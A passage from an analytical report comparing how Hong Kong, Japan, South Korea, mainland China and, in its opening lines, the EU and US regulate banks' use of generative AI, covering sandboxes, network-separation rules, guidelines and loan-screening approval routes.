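The saving implied by the memo figure depends heavily on the baseline. If the old process took an eight-hour day and a loan officer needs two hours to check the new draft against the borrower's accounts, the task now takes two hours and five minutes. That is a saving of about 74%, which is still large but well below the 99% implied by comparing one day with five minutes. The day may also have included time when the file sat in a queue, in which case staff saved less work than the figure suggests.

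To measure the gain properly, a bank could give the same fifty cases to two groups of investigators, one with the tool and one without, and compare the time taken and the mistakes made. The published results include no such comparison, so they do not show how much of the gain came from the tool rather than from better data, a simplified form or the extra attention a pilot brings. The banks and their suppliers also had an interest in good results, and staff who volunteer for a pilot tend to like new tools.

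The quality scores need the same care. One bank adapted a model with 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, to write up money-laundering cases. It scored the drafts with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure from 0 to 1 how much the wording overlaps with a text written by a person. The model scored below 0.02 with careful instructions alone and above 0.86 after further training on 1,000 annotated narratives.

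The jump in score is evidence that training on the bank's own examples taught the model the bank's format and vocabulary. It is little evidence of factual accuracy, because a draft that named the wrong account holder but otherwise matched the reference would score almost as high as a correct one. A score as high as 0.86 also suggests that the narratives are formulaic or that the test cases closely resembled the training ones.

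Another bank trained a small model to find investment ideas in financial news and had a large language model judge the results on 500 articles, which rated the final version above its predecessor in about 70% of cases. The bank also counted a "hit" when the small model agreed with a large one. This agreement shows that the small model imitates the large one well, which is useful for cutting costs, but nobody checked whether the investment ideas were any good.

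### Invented answers

The banks' work on invented answers is more instructive, partly because they reported what went wrong. They started with prompts, which can instruct the model to use only the text it receives, list the sentences that support its answer, and refer the customer to the call centre if the text has no answer. One bank made its model give a confidence level and leave the answer blank unless that level was high.

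Banks generally found that prompts alone could not produce good answers consistently, since small changes in wording altered the output. The HKMA calls prompting "a mitigation, not a guarantee".

They then combined it with other methods. One bank lowered the model's "temperature", which controls how often it picks a less likely next piece of text, to between 0.1 and 0.3. It also limited each choice to the 10 to 30 most likely candidates. These settings make answers more consistent but add no information to the model, so if its most likely answer is wrong, it will give that wrong answer more reliably.

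Several banks used retrieval-augmented generation, which slows replies a little but lets readers check the source. Retrieval also keeps answers current, whereas extra training reflects the bank's documents only as they were on the day of training. Some banks combined the two, since a model without banking training may misinterpret the passages it retrieves.

Extra training also caused problems. One bank found that product and service names in the training data made its model less accurate, so it taught the model to write placeholders, which ordinary software then filled in from a live database. This is perhaps the most transferable idea in the report, because the model cannot invent a name or number that software fills in. Another bank found that its model invented details in fraud records because it had too few training examples and had in effect memorised them, so the bank added varied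 ones.

The HKMA's report recommends tracking a hallucination rate, the share of replies that contain fabricated or unverifiable information. It does not publish that rate for any bank, before or after these measures, so other banks cannot tell which measures helped most. One bank tested its chatbot for bias using pairs of questions that differed in a single demographic detail, and assessed more than 500 results. The report describes the test well but does not give the outcome.

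A test of that size would in any case probably miss rare errors. If a chatbot gives one seriously wrong answer in 10,000 conversations, the chance of seeing one in 500 is about 5%. At that rate, a bank with a million conversations a year would give around 100 seriously wrong answers, which only monitoring after launch can find.

The report describes setbacks, but each comes with a remedy, and it presents none of the 15 uses as abandoned. Nine of the ten banks published fact sheets about their projects, which the HKMA notes do not necessarily represent its views. Other banks would learn more from reading about a tool that a bank dropped and why. Banks have little incentive to volunteer this information, and a regulator that publishes mainly successes makes the technology look easier than it is.

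### From 10 banks to four regulators

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2025), the covering letter to the report, the HKMA encouraged every bank to review the lessons. The instruction is gentle, but a supervisor may well ask a bank whether it did so. On the same day, the HKMA (2025) said the trials had also led to Project Noor, in which it is working with the Bank for International Settlements' innovation arm and other regulators on a toolkit for explaining AI outputs.

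The HKMA (2025) had announced the second cohort two weeks earlier, on 15 October. It chose 27 uses, involving 20 banks and 14 technology partners, from over 60 proposals. According to the Digital Policy Office's *Accelerating A.I. Innovation*, trials began in early 2026, and the HKMA had added workshops where banks meet technology companies before settling on a project. One workshop, on deepfakes, brought smaller banks together with technology firms.

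The second cohort focuses on what the HKMA calls "A.I. vs. A.I.", in which one model checks the output of another. When the HKMA (2025) opened applications in April 2025, its deputy chief executive, Arthur Yuen, described this as a move towards using AI in banks' second and third lines of defence. A model can read every chatbot reply, while a compliance officer can read only a few. But if both models were trained on similar data, the checking model may miss the first model's errors, so a bank would need to test it against human judgments before relying on it. The HKMA also says that people should still oversee critical decisions.

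On 5 March 2026 the scheme expanded beyond banking. The HKMA and the regulators of securities firms (SFC), insurers (IA) and mandatory pension schemes (MPFA) invited applications in their *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2026). Payment companies could also apply. Participants pay nothing for the computing, may choose any technology partner or none, and must submit a final report. The regulators describe the trials as suitable for experiments and early validation, not large-scale deployment.

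The first cohort under the new arrangement, the GenA.I. Sandbox++, followed on 27 August 2026. The HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++* reports 36 uses, chosen from nearly 100 proposals and involving 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners. The MPFA's *List of selected participants for the first cohort of the GenA.I. Sandbox++* (2026) includes insurers such as AXA and FWD, the payment companies Octopus and WeChat Pay, and technology partners such as Google, IBM and Tencent Cloud.

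Some of the proposed uses go well beyond drafting, such as "agentic payment", in which an AI agent makes payments, and a model that evaluates a chatbot's replies in real time. Projects usually last six to eight months, so the results should come between late February and late April 2027.

The HKMA uses the same method outside the sandbox. It held a workshop in November 2025 on using AI against financial crime, gave banks technical support afterwards, and published their approaches in *Supporting Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Financial Crime* on 22 June 2026. But banks with significant operations in Hong Kong had already submitted plans for adopting AI in this work, and the HKMA told them to keep the plans under review and report progress when asked. Their participation is therefore no longer purely voluntary, and they have to explain slow progress.

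### Japan's discussion paper and forum

Japan's FSA published the first version of its AI discussion paper in March 2025. From June to December 2025, it ran a public-private forum where financial firms and outside experts compared uses, controls and legal doubts. It published version 1.1 of the paper on 3 March 2026. The FSA says firms need not solve every problem in the paper before they adopt AI.

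The forum changed the paper's account of customer services. Firms were by then launching or planning narrow versions of these services, and the FSA found that they were starting to agree on how to reduce the risks. Version 1.1 groups their measures into four stages.

A customer might ask a bank's chatbot whether to move some savings into a foreign bond fund. In the first stage, design and testing, the bank restricts the chatbot's sources, adds filters that block forbidden statements such as promises of guaranteed profit, and tests both before launch. Firms at the forum suggested starting with administrative tasks, such as a change of address, and moving towards transactions as they gain experience. A cautious bank following that approach would not yet let its chatbot answer the bond question.

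The second stage is explanation to customers. Before the conversation starts, the bank tells the customer that AI will answer and may be wrong. During the conversation, the system shows its sources and uses diagrams or video where text is hard to follow. One proposal was to divide the conversation into phases and have the system check that the customer understands each one before continuing. This might work for a risky fund, though customers may learn to click through the checks as they do with terms and conditions.

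Third, the bank monitors the chatbot. It stores conversations, at least the riskier ones, checks them for improper answers, and contacts the customer if it finds one. It also counts how often the chatbot recommends each product. If the chatbot recommends the same fund to 80% of customers with quite different needs, something is wrong, even if each conversation looks acceptable by itself.

The last stage, governance, applies to all the others. Senior managers set goals, staff learn enough about AI to notice problems, and controls get stricter as the risk rises. The FSA thinks nobody can set good rules in advance for a technology that changes this fast, so it recommends "agile governance", in which a firm sets goals and revises its methods in quick cycles.

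These are examples, not requirements, but the FSA says it will refer to them when firms ask for advice on AI. So a bank that asks about a new chatbot will probably hear about the four stages, and a careful compliance department will treat them as a checklist.

### Old rules and new questions

The FSA calls its stance technology-neutral, so it starts from existing law. Clarifying an old rule has the advantage that its definitions, exceptions, penalties and past interpretations already exist. A new AI rule would need all of these and might conflict with the old one.

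In one such case the forum examined, a securities firm wanted its systems subsidiary to build an AI tool from recorded customer conversations. Japanese rules restrict the sharing of customers' non-public information within a financial group, so the firm was unsure whether it had to remove that information first, which could make the recordings nearly useless. The FSA pointed to an existing exception for information needed to maintain and manage computer systems, which it had long interpreted to include developing them. The firm therefore does not necessarily have to remove the information, provided the department that handles the system has effective measures against leaks.

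Answering the question took one paragraph and no new law. The exception might have been enough for a confident lawyer, but firms were unsure enough to ask, and their doubt presumably held some of them back.

The FSA gave less definite answers to two other questions. One was whether data scientists may see recordings that could contain inside information about listed companies. The FSA said that giving them access is not automatically improper, but that the answer depends on the facts. The other was whether an AI system that recommends a product is "soliciting" the customer, which would trigger the duties that apply to salespeople. The FSA said it would decide case by case, using the usual test of whether the firm is approaching a particular person to attract them into a transaction.

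Outside experts gave opinions on data protection, including that the restriction on sending personal data abroad depends mainly on where the AI company is, not where its servers are. These opinions are helpful but lack the authority of a ruling by the privacy regulator.

### Do banks know what is required?

One objection to both approaches is that banks cannot comply with unwritten expectations, and Japanese firms have raised it. In the 2024 survey, they most often asked for clarification on personal data, followed by IT governance, model risk management and cybersecurity. Some hoped that the authorities or an industry body would eventually publish guidelines on testing generative AI, and said that until then each firm would have to manage by trial and error.

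The FSA replies that committing to particular measures would be a mistake while the technology is changing so quickly. It promises to keep talking to firms, explain how rules apply, and revise its principles and guidelines if it finds a gap. The HKMA responds by publishing good practices as they emerge from the trials.

The reply is convincing for technical controls. During Hong Kong's first cohort, common models could process between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, or pieces of text, at a time. Some can now process far more, so a 2024 rule on how banks should split long documents would already need rewriting. Detailed text also leaves some of the uncertainty in place, as ASIFMA's questions about Singapore's draft showed.

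The reply is less convincing on legal questions. Whether a chatbot's recommendation counts as solicitation has little to do with how fast models improve. The FSA reasonably says firms must first describe their plans, since it cannot rule on a product that does not exist. But a firm may not want to pay to design an investment chatbot until it knows whether a salesperson's duties apply.

Japan's FSA runs a FinTech Support Desk that answers firms' legal questions about new services. It received 2,603 questions between 2015 and December 2025, including some about chatbots and investment advice. The desk favours speed and does not reply in writing. A firm that wants a written answer has to use a separate procedure under Japan's industrial competitiveness law. This matters to a bank's lawyers because an unwritten answer is hard to rely on once the officials who gave it have changed jobs.

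Japanese institutions adopted generative AI quickly without detailed rules, which suggests that uncertainty about the rules has not held back ordinary internal tools. Services for customers have developed more slowly. Legal doubt and fear of invented answers are both possible reasons, and the surveys do not separate them.

Both approaches also lack public consultation. Singapore's industry could object to MAS's draft before it became final, whereas lessons from a sandbox reach banks as finished advice. If supervisors later ask why a bank has not adopted that advice, it will have become an expectation that nobody outside the trials had a chance to dispute.

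Small banks probably suffer most from the uncertainty, since they have fewer lawyers and engineers to interpret general principles. Hong Kong's workshops are partly for them. In Japan, the FSA plans to use money from the 2025 supplementary budget for trials with regional financial institutions. The trials would test tools that answer customers' enquiries from a bank's own documents, or answer staff questions about a company's accounts. The FSA intends to review the tools for legal and compliance problems and then publish usage policies that other regional institutions can follow.

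## South Korea and mainland China: network rules, approvals and fixed limits

South Korea and mainland China require banks to meet certain conditions before using generative AI for some purposes. In South Korea, the most important condition has been network separation, a 2013 cybersecurity rule that Korea's FSC has been loosening since 2024. In mainland China, the NFRA issued a document in June 2026 that lists high-risk uses, names the committee that must approve them, and bars banks from training generative models on customers' personal data. Both regulators have also written broader guidelines that resemble Singapore's and Taiwan's.

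### Why set conditions first

Korea's FSC argues mainly from past attacks. *Fighting AI with AI* (Park, 2026) describes a 2013 cyberattack that paralysed the computer systems of several banks and broadcasters. The separation rule followed. It is meant to contain break-ins, so that a hacker who takes over an employee's email on the internet side cannot reach the system that holds account balances.

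The attacks have continued. The authorities received reports of 40 security incidents at 37 financial companies between 30 September 2026, when Shinhan Bank confirmed a data breach, and 3 November. The incidents exposed more than 473,000 records, and customers cannot undo such leaks. The thieves took at least 1 billion won (roughly $700,000), a small sum for the industry.

The regulators also appeal to public trust. Lee Eog-weon, chair of Korea's FSC, told the industry on 5 November that a financial company that cannot protect its customers' information and property has already lost its reason to exist (손, 2026, *걸어잠갔던 '금융권 망(網)' 전면 풀린다*).

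The NFRA puts more weight on financial stability. It warns that AI could amplify market swings by making institutions' investment strategies more alike. If twenty banks' tools process the same bad news and recommend selling the same bonds, the price will fall further than the news justifies. The NFRA also worries that opaque models could leave nobody accountable when an important process fails.

Some evidence links heavier use of technology to greater risk. In *Artificial Intelligence and Risk-Taking in Banking*, Ongena, Drăgan and colleagues (2026) studied major listed Chinese banks from 2013 to 2024. They found that a one-standard-deviation rise in a bank's AI intensity went with a fall of about 22% the next year in its Z-score, which is lower for banks closer to insolvency. The effect came mainly through more volatile earnings and lower profits. But most of those years came before generative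 AI, and the AI index also counts cloud computing and big data, so the results are weak evidence about the risks of tools that draft credit memos.

The risk of data leaks is the best reason to impose conditions before use, because nobody can reverse a leak, whereas a bank can usually correct a bad memo. Financial stability is a weaker reason for project-by-project approval. No single bank's tool causes herding, and a bank's own committee cannot see what other banks are doing. Only a regulator that collects information from all of them could detect it.

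### How network separation blocked generative AI

The rule requires a physical gap between internet-connected computers and the systems that handle customer and transaction data, according to The Investor. Most generative AI runs on the supplier's servers, so an employee's question has to travel over the internet, and a computer on the internal network cannot send it.

An employee could use a second computer connected to the internet, but it cannot open the loan file, so it is useful only for general questions. The bank could also run a model on its own servers inside the internal network, but it would have to buy the hardware and choose a model that the developer lets others download, which rules out most of the leading commercial ones.

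Firms complained for years that South Korea's network separation rules made their work inefficient and kept out new technology, according to Asia Economy's *Increased Use of Generative AI in Financial Sector*. On 13 August 2024, the FSC published a roadmap for changing the rules. Kim Byoung-hwan, then its chairman, said they had been "isolating Korea from the rest of the world", according to *Network separation rules for financial firms set for easing*. Firms could now apply through the regulatory sandbox to connect outside models such as ChatGPT to their internal networks, and a permanent legal framework was to come later.

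South Korea's sandbox lifts a legal prohibition, so a bank that needs an outside model cannot go ahead without an exemption. The FSC grants the exemption for a limited period by designating the product an "innovative financial service". In Hong Kong, a bank that fails to get a place in the HKMA's trials can still build its tool.

According to Choi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Fintech 2026*, exempted firms may use generative AI on pseudonymised credit information, in which codes replace names and other identifiers. The review covers the tool's purpose, the data it uses and its security. Korea's FSC may also require stronger security and particular contract terms with an overseas AI supplier.

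Because Korea approved services one by one, a bank needed a new designation when it changed the underlying model. Suppliers replace their models often, so this must have been a serious nuisance. In April 2026 Korea's FSC began accepting written confirmation for simple model changes with low security risk, according to Asia Economy's *AI Financial Service Launches Accelerated*.

The exemptions did allow firms to use AI. In October 2026 the Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), which inspects financial firms for Korea's FSC, put the average number of AI services at 6.9 per firm, up 24%, according to 이진실 (2026), in *금감원 "AI 보안 역량 갖춘 금융사, 망분리 전면 해제 검토"*. The average covers all kinds of AI and doesn't show how many of the services are trivial.

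### How far the rule has moved

Korea's FSC made two more exceptions in 2026. The first covers software that a supplier runs in the cloud, such as project-tracking programs. The FSC opened a short public consultation in January, and the amended supervisory regulation took effect on 20 April. Firms no longer need sandbox approval to use such software for administrative and back-office work. *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service* (2026) sets out the limits. The exception excludes personal identification and credit information, and a firm that wants to process even pseudonymised personal data must still go through the sandbox. The Financial Security Institute (FSI), the industry's security body, screens each program first, and the firm must check its own compliance every six months.

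Korea's FSC made the second exception in response to a new threat. Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, can find weaknesses in software, which helps both attackers and defenders. In *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector*, the FSC (2026) offered one-year no-action letters to firms that wanted to use such models and cloud security tools for defence. A no-action letter is a promise not to penalise conduct that a rule would otherwise forbid.

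At first, only the 49 companies with at least 10 trillion won in assets (about $7 billion) and 1,000 permanent staff could apply, and ten large ones took part from June. The government's interim review found that the models searched several million to tens of millions of lines of code within hours. The government judged that the weaknesses they found were unlikely to cause immediate incidents because other defences stood in front of them, according to Financial News' *"Active Response to Claude Mythos Threats"...FSC Eases Eligibility for Second Test* (2026). It did not say how many weaknesses the models found, so outsiders cannot judge how much the exercise achieved.

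| Exception | In use since | What it allows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox exemption | The August 2024 roadmap | Generative AI from outside suppliers, including on pseudonymised credit data | Korea's FSC, service by service |
| Cloud software exception | 20 April 2026 | Administrative and back-office software without personal data | No case-by-case approval, but the FSI screens the program |
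| Security no-action letter | June 2026 | AI and cloud tools for finding weaknesses and defending systems | Korea's FSC, firm by firm, for one year |

In early September Korea's FSC widened the security round to 75 eligible firms and planned to choose up to 15 of them. After the breach at Shinhan, Lee was still urging the industry on 4 October to move quickly to build defences that use AI against AI. Within two days, in *AI는 AI로 맞선다더니… 무더기 해킹사고에 망분리 속도조절*, 박 and 조 (2026) accused the authorities of zigzagging. By 7 October the regulator had postponed the second round, according to 이진실's *금융 망분리 완화 왜 멈춰 섰나* (2026).

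A month later, on 5 November, the regulator announced a task force to replace network separation altogether, with a plan due by the first quarter of 2027. The task force's agenda includes protecting data according to its importance and the "zero trust" principle, under which a system checks every request even if it comes from inside the network. The regulator also intends to make the security exception permanent by amending the supervisory regulation.

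On 1 December 2026, South Korea's financial regulator again said it would widen the exceptions to its network separation rule and lift the rule only for firms with a high level of security (도, 2026, *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다*). As of early December, the rule still applies to every bank without an exemption, so a bank that wants an outside model to read loan files still needs one.

The autumn's breaches could be evidence that Korea needs the separation rule or that the rule has failed. The hackers got in through loan and business-support systems that had outside connections, not through the core banking network. That fits the view that separation protects the systems it covers, but also the view that separating the core does nothing for the hundreds of thousands of customers whose records are held elsewhere. Hwang Suk-jin, a security professor at Dongguk University, told Park that regulators should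 vary the rule with the importance of the systems and data. That seems right, since a meeting summariser and a payments ledger need different degrees of separation.

### Korea's guidelines from 2021 to 2026

On 8 July 2021, Korea's FSC published guidelines to address unfair or inaccurate AI, which network separation was not meant to deal with. KIRI (2021), an insurance research institute, described them as a model code, meaning that they set a standard without legal penalties. The FSC had first compared other countries' approaches. According to its slides for the July 2021 meeting, most countries used non-binding guidance, and the content was largely similar whatever the legal form, with the European Union's draft AI law as the exception.

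The 2021 guidelines excluded AI that does not affect customers, such as tools for managing staff or simple efficiency aids, but covered companies outside finance that supply services such as credit scoring. Firms had to write ethical principles, assign responsibility for AI and adopt a risk policy. Where AI strongly influenced decisions such as loan screening, they also needed an internal approval procedure and a separate person in charge, according to Kim in *Financial Services Commission Unveils 'AI Guidelines in Finance'*.

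A practical guide followed in August 2022. In April 2023 the regulator added security guidelines and a framework for verifying AI credit-scoring models, in *AI 기반 신용평가모형 및 금융분야 AI 보안 가이드라인* (2023). By late 2025 generative AI had spread and parliament had passed a general AI statute, so the regulator drafted a replacement. The old text followed the stages of a project, from planning to monitoring. The new one has seven principles, which Korea's FSC (2026) presented on 18 June 2026 and brought into force on 22 June:

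- governance: chief executives and other executives pay close attention to AI and assign specific roles and responsibilities
- legitimacy: every use complies with financial law and AI law
- means of assistance: for now, AI assists people, who supervise it and keep final responsibility for decisions
- credibility: the data and models are reliable
- financial stability: firms keep potential risks to the financial system to a minimum, from design and training onwards
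- good faith: consumers' interests come first
- security: firms set security standards, then keep checking and improving them

The guidelines are self-regulatory and apply to all financial companies, including fintech businesses. Each firm decides how fully to apply them based on its staff and resources, how widely it uses AI and how risky the service is. The law firm 세종 (2026) notes that they also cover companies outside finance whose AI can affect financial transactions.

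The principles are broad enough that most banks could claim to follow them already. The details are in two companion documents, a risk management framework from the FSS and a security guidebook from the FSI, and a helpdesk answers firms' questions. The late-2025 draft was more demanding about organisation, calling for a top decision-making body, such as an AI ethics committee, and an independent unit for AI risk. Lawyers at Bae, Kim & Lee, writing in Korea Economic Daily's *Environmental Shifts for AI in Finance*, thought this reasonable but asked how the new unit would divide the work with existing compliance and risk departments. If all three check the same tool, each may rely on the others.

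### What the AI statute adds

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. It singles out "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields. The list includes judging or evaluating people in loan screening.

A business that provides high-impact AI must run a risk management plan, protect users, keep people in charge of the system and keep records of these measures. As far as is technically feasible, it must also be able to explain a result, the main criteria behind it and the data used to train the model. It must tell users in advance that a service uses high-impact or generative AI. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. For a large bank, the fine matters much less than reputational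 damage and scrutiny from its own supervisor.

The act does not create a licence. A business must decide for itself whether its system is high-impact, and it can ask the science ministry to confirm. A tool that recommends refusing a loan is clearly evaluating the borrower, but one that only summarises the borrower's payslips is harder to classify, because the order in which it presents the facts could still influence the loan officer.

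Korea's FSC gives the act precedence over the guidelines. For high-impact AI, firms must follow the act even where the guidelines would allow them discretion. A small lender may therefore take a light approach to governing its document summariser but cannot scale down its statutory duties for loan screening. The guidelines also cover matters that the act does not, such as financial stability. Complying with both does not exempt a firm from network separation.

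### The NFRA's 32 measures

On 18 June 2026, the same day as the Korean announcement, the NFRA issued its *Guiding Opinions* (2026) on how banks and insurers should develop and use AI. The Asian Banker's *Can China's banks turn AI governance from a board mandate* (2026) describes it as the regulator's first dedicated AI framework for these institutions. Its 32 measures cover governance, development, data, computing power, risk, security and supervision. The NFRA addressed it to state-owned, joint-stock and foreign banks, insurers, wealth managers and financial holding companies, and told its local offices to forward it to locally incorporated institutions.

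Alongside the restrictions in the document, the NFRA supports the use of generative AI where the risks are controllable, asks banks to explore AI agents cautiously, and wants them to rely more on technology they control. An official told Jiang (2026), in *Nation promotes safe AI adoption in finance*, that the document was meant both to regulate AI and to prevent the risks arising from it.

The NFRA's guiding opinions rank below statutes and formal regulatory rules, and they set no fines of their own. They still carry more weight than the Korean guidelines because the NFRA tells its local offices to inspect banks, correct those that carry out the measures poorly, and punish violations strictly. Banking law already lets it penalize banks that manage their risks imprudently. The opinions have applied since the day of issue, with no transition period, whereas Singapore's banks got one to two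 years.

Much of the text describes what institutions "should" do or what the NFRA "encourages". A few provisions use "must" or "must not", and compliance departments will look at these first. They include committee approval for high-risk uses and the ban on training with personal data.

High-risk uses are those that involve:

- movements of funds
- asset valuation
- credit approval
- insurance underwriting and claims
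- risk management
- customers' direct interests or the conclusion of a financial contract

In the Chinese text, the whole list appears to describe uses of generative AI, though English versions are less clear on this. If so, the list would exclude a traditional scorecard that rejects small loans by itself but include a language model that helps a person decide on the same loans. This difference is odd, since the scorecard makes more decisions with less supervision. Perhaps the NFRA thought existing rules on credit models were enough. The scorecard would still be subject to control, because banks must grade every AI use by the importance of the business, the scale of use, the effect on customers, reliance on the model and its complexity. These factors include all three of MAS's measures.

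An institution's own risk management committee must approve any high-risk use before it starts. The bank must then monitor the use, set the conditions for an emergency shutdown, and keep a backup system or manual process ready. Banks that use generative AI in high-risk settings or in services to the public must also report this to the NFRA or its local office, with no stated requirement to wait for permission. If the regulator compares these reports, it can look across banks for the herding it is concerned about.

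Banks may not use names, identity numbers, mobile numbers, bank card numbers or other personal or private data to train or optimise generative models. The reasons are technical as much as legal. A language model can memorise rare strings from its training text and repeat them later, so one customer's phone number could appear in an answer to another. The bank also has no reliable way to delete a single record from a trained model, as it would from a database.

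The ban would have changed at least one project in Hong Kong's sandbox, where a bank trained its model on 1,000 annotated money-laundering narratives. A mainland bank could do something similar only after removing the personal details, and it is less clear how much it must remove. Under China's privacy law, a record in which a code replaces the name is still personal information if somebody can reverse the code. A strict reading of the ban would therefore rule out training on tokenised loan files. But the NFRA also tells banks to improve their data-masking standards, which would make little sense if they couldn't use masked data, so a looser reading that allows such training is at least plausible.

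The ban does not mention the information that a bank enters when using a model. For example, a loan officer's question about a particular borrower is neither training nor optimisation. Other rules govern this use, including the NFRA's data security measures for banks and insurers, which require notice and consent for handling personal information and limit its collection to what the business needs.

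### One loan-screening assistant, two routes

Suppose a bank wants a personal loan assistant that reads the application, payslips and account history, writes a summary, and recommends approval, refusal or a closer look. A loan officer makes the final decision. The assistant runs on a general-purpose model on an outside company's servers.

In South Korea, the lending department first takes the proposal to the bank's AI governance body. The guidelines let the bank decide how elaborate to make this step, but for loan screening a careful bank would want a named owner and approval from staff outside lending. The bank also concludes that the assistant is high-impact under the AI act, or asks the science ministry whether it is, and prepares its risk plan, explanations and notice to applicants.

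The cloud software exception to Korea's network rules does not cover the assistant, because it handles personal credit information. A no-action letter does not cover it either, because it has nothing to do with cybersecurity. The bank therefore has to apply to Korea's FSC to have the assistant designated as an innovative financial service. It would have to describe the purpose, the data and the safeguards, and build a step that replaces identifiers with codes before any data leaves the internal network. That step is harder to build for payslips, because names and employers appear in different places on each one. The bank may also need the applicant's consent, since Korean rules generally require individual, prior consent for the use of personal credit data.

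The bank can launch once Korea's FSC grants the exemption, which comes with conditions. If the supplier later releases a new version and the security risk is low, written confirmation is enough.

In mainland China, the proposal goes to the department that leads on AI, under a specialised committee designated by the board. The bank enters the assistant in its list of AI uses. The assistant is graded high-risk because credit approval is on the high-risk list. Technical staff test the model's performance, security and compliance, and confirm that the supplier has filed it with the cyberspace authorities. The supplier must also be on the bank's list of approved partners. Before adapting the model to its own lending, the bank removes personal data from the training material.

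If the risk management committee then approves the use, the bank reports it to the NFRA or its local office and labels AI-generated content that customers see. Where the model is not explainable enough, a person initially makes the final decision.

| Step | South Korea, December 2026 | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| Approval inside the bank | The bank's own AI governance body, in a form the bank chooses | The risk management committee, which must approve |
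| Clearance to use the outside model | Korea's FSC, by exempting the service from network separation | The bank's own assessment, for a model already filed with the cyberspace authorities |
| Legal classification | The bank, or the science ministry if the bank asks | The NFRA's list settles it |
| Contact with the financial regulator | Application before launch | A report, with no approval |
| Customers' data | Pseudonymised, on the exemption's terms | No personal data in training or optimisation |
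| New version of the model | Written confirmation if the risk is low, otherwise a new designation | The bank assesses and records the change itself |

South Korean regulators focus mainly on the AI assistant's network connection and data, and much less on whether it gives sound advice on loans. In mainland China, that judgment falls to a committee of the bank that will profit from the loans. A committee that has to take responsibility for the risk may ask better questions than an official who has never seen the bank's loan book, but it is also under more pressure to approve the assistant.

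A Korean bank could avoid the application and the wait by running a model on its own servers, but it would have to pay for the hardware. It would still have its duties under the AI act.

### Cost, delay and the advantage to large banks

People in South Korea usually complain about delay, and justifiably. The first general exception to the network rules came 20 months after the August 2024 roadmap, and it excludes personal data. Other obstacles would remain even if the network barrier were removed. 이현정's *AI은행 첫 관문 '망분리' 풀렸지만* (July 2026) points to the consent rules for credit data and uncertainty about what AI agents may do.

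Korea's FSC has conceded part of this. It said in May that easing the rule slowly could hold the industry back. Its December plan would replace individual prior consent with something more workable and let affiliates and partners share limited information. The FSC defends the phased approach by saying that firms differ in their ability to protect themselves. The October postponement further delayed the security round, but granting new exemptions during a run of breaches would have been hard to defend.

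In mainland China, most of the delay will arise inside the banks. If a quarter of China Merchants Bank's 856 uses of large models were on the high-risk list, its risk committee would have 214 to approve, or about 18 at each monthly meeting for a year. At that rate, the committee would either approve most of them with little scrutiny or become the bank's main source of delay. The NFRA has promised to review its policies every year and to work with other agencies on a technical framework for generative AI, which might shorten the committee's discussions.

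Compliance also costs small banks proportionally more, because a committee, a set of tests and a fallback process take much the same effort whether a bank has 200 branches or five. Wu Zewei, a researcher affiliated with a Chinese commercial bank, told 经济参考报 that the opinions would raise the compliance threshold in the short term, but expected common standards to make competition fairer. Two other analysts in the same article expected the gap between strong and weak institutions to widen. That gap is already wide, as Qinhuangdao Bank was seeking bids for a data-query project worth 1.3 million yuan, while Industrial and Commercial Bank of China said its AI did 55,000 person-years of work annually.

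The NFRA encourages large institutions to share computing power, technology and management experience with smaller ones, and supports smaller banks that want to build tools together or use national computing centres. This should lower small banks' costs, but it would also make them dependent on competitors, and the NFRA itself warns banks against relying too heavily on a few suppliers.

South Korea's first security round gave large firms an explicit advantage because it had a size threshold. Fintech companies could not apply, and their association repeatedly asked Korea's FSC to include them, as 손 (2026) reported in *핀테크 대상 AI 보안 목적 망분리 가이드라인 12월 나온다*. The regulator responded in September by cutting the threshold to 2 trillion won in assets and 300 staff and admitting 16 electronic payment and similar businesses.

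It also promised a support centre at the FSI to check smaller firms' systems for weaknesses, a research centre, and money for fintech companies' security inspections. Asia Economy's *Financial Authorities Permit Use of AI and SaaS for Security Purposes* described the centres in May. Six months later, 이은서 (2026) wrote in *금융권 AI 보안망, 당국에 기대서만은 안 된다* that smaller firms still lacked the specialists and the budget.

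Korea's FSC plans to lift network separation first for the firms with the strongest security, which will mostly be the large ones. Lifting the rule for everyone at once would be fairer to small banks but worse for their customers, who would be relying on the industry's thinnest security teams. A one-year lead for large banks is probably acceptable, but a five-year lead would let them build products that small banks cannot match. The task force has not yet said what a small bank must do to qualify.

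## The European Union and the United States: a binding statute and supervisory guidance

South Korea and mainland China regulate AI in banks mostly through their financial regulators. The European Union relies on the AI Act of 2024, a statute that covers every industry and carries fines. The United States has no federal law of that kind. Three agencies supervise its banks and publish guidance for them: the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Older laws on lending, consumer protection and prudent management also apply to AI.

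The AI Act requires little of most AI tools that banks use, while US law places real requirements on loan decisions, the use that matters most to customers. The contrast between the EU's binding statute and US supervisory guidance often leads people to conclude, wrongly, that the EU regulates all bank AI strictly and that the US does not regulate it.

### The case for a statute

Complaints from rejected loan applicants will rarely uncover bias, because it shows up across thousands of decisions that only the bank can see. This is the best argument for the EU's approach. The AI Act requires checks for bias before a credit-scoring system goes into use. It also gives applicants a right to an explanation of the AI's part in the decision, whether or not a supervisor is looking into the bank.

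A company that breaches the EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with about $20,000 under South Korea's AI act.

The same statute also applies in all 27 EU countries, so a bank that lends in ten of them can prepare one set of documents. Fintech lenders that no banking supervisor inspects have the same duties as banks. A change of government in one country cannot remove the borrower's rights, because only the European Parliament and the member states together can amend the act.

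### Which bank uses the AI Act covers

Advisense's *The EU AI Act and Its Implications for Credit Risk Models* (2025) sets out the act's four risk levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The act bans unacceptable uses, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. High-risk uses carry the heaviest duties, limited-risk uses mainly require disclosure, and minimal-risk uses carry almost none.

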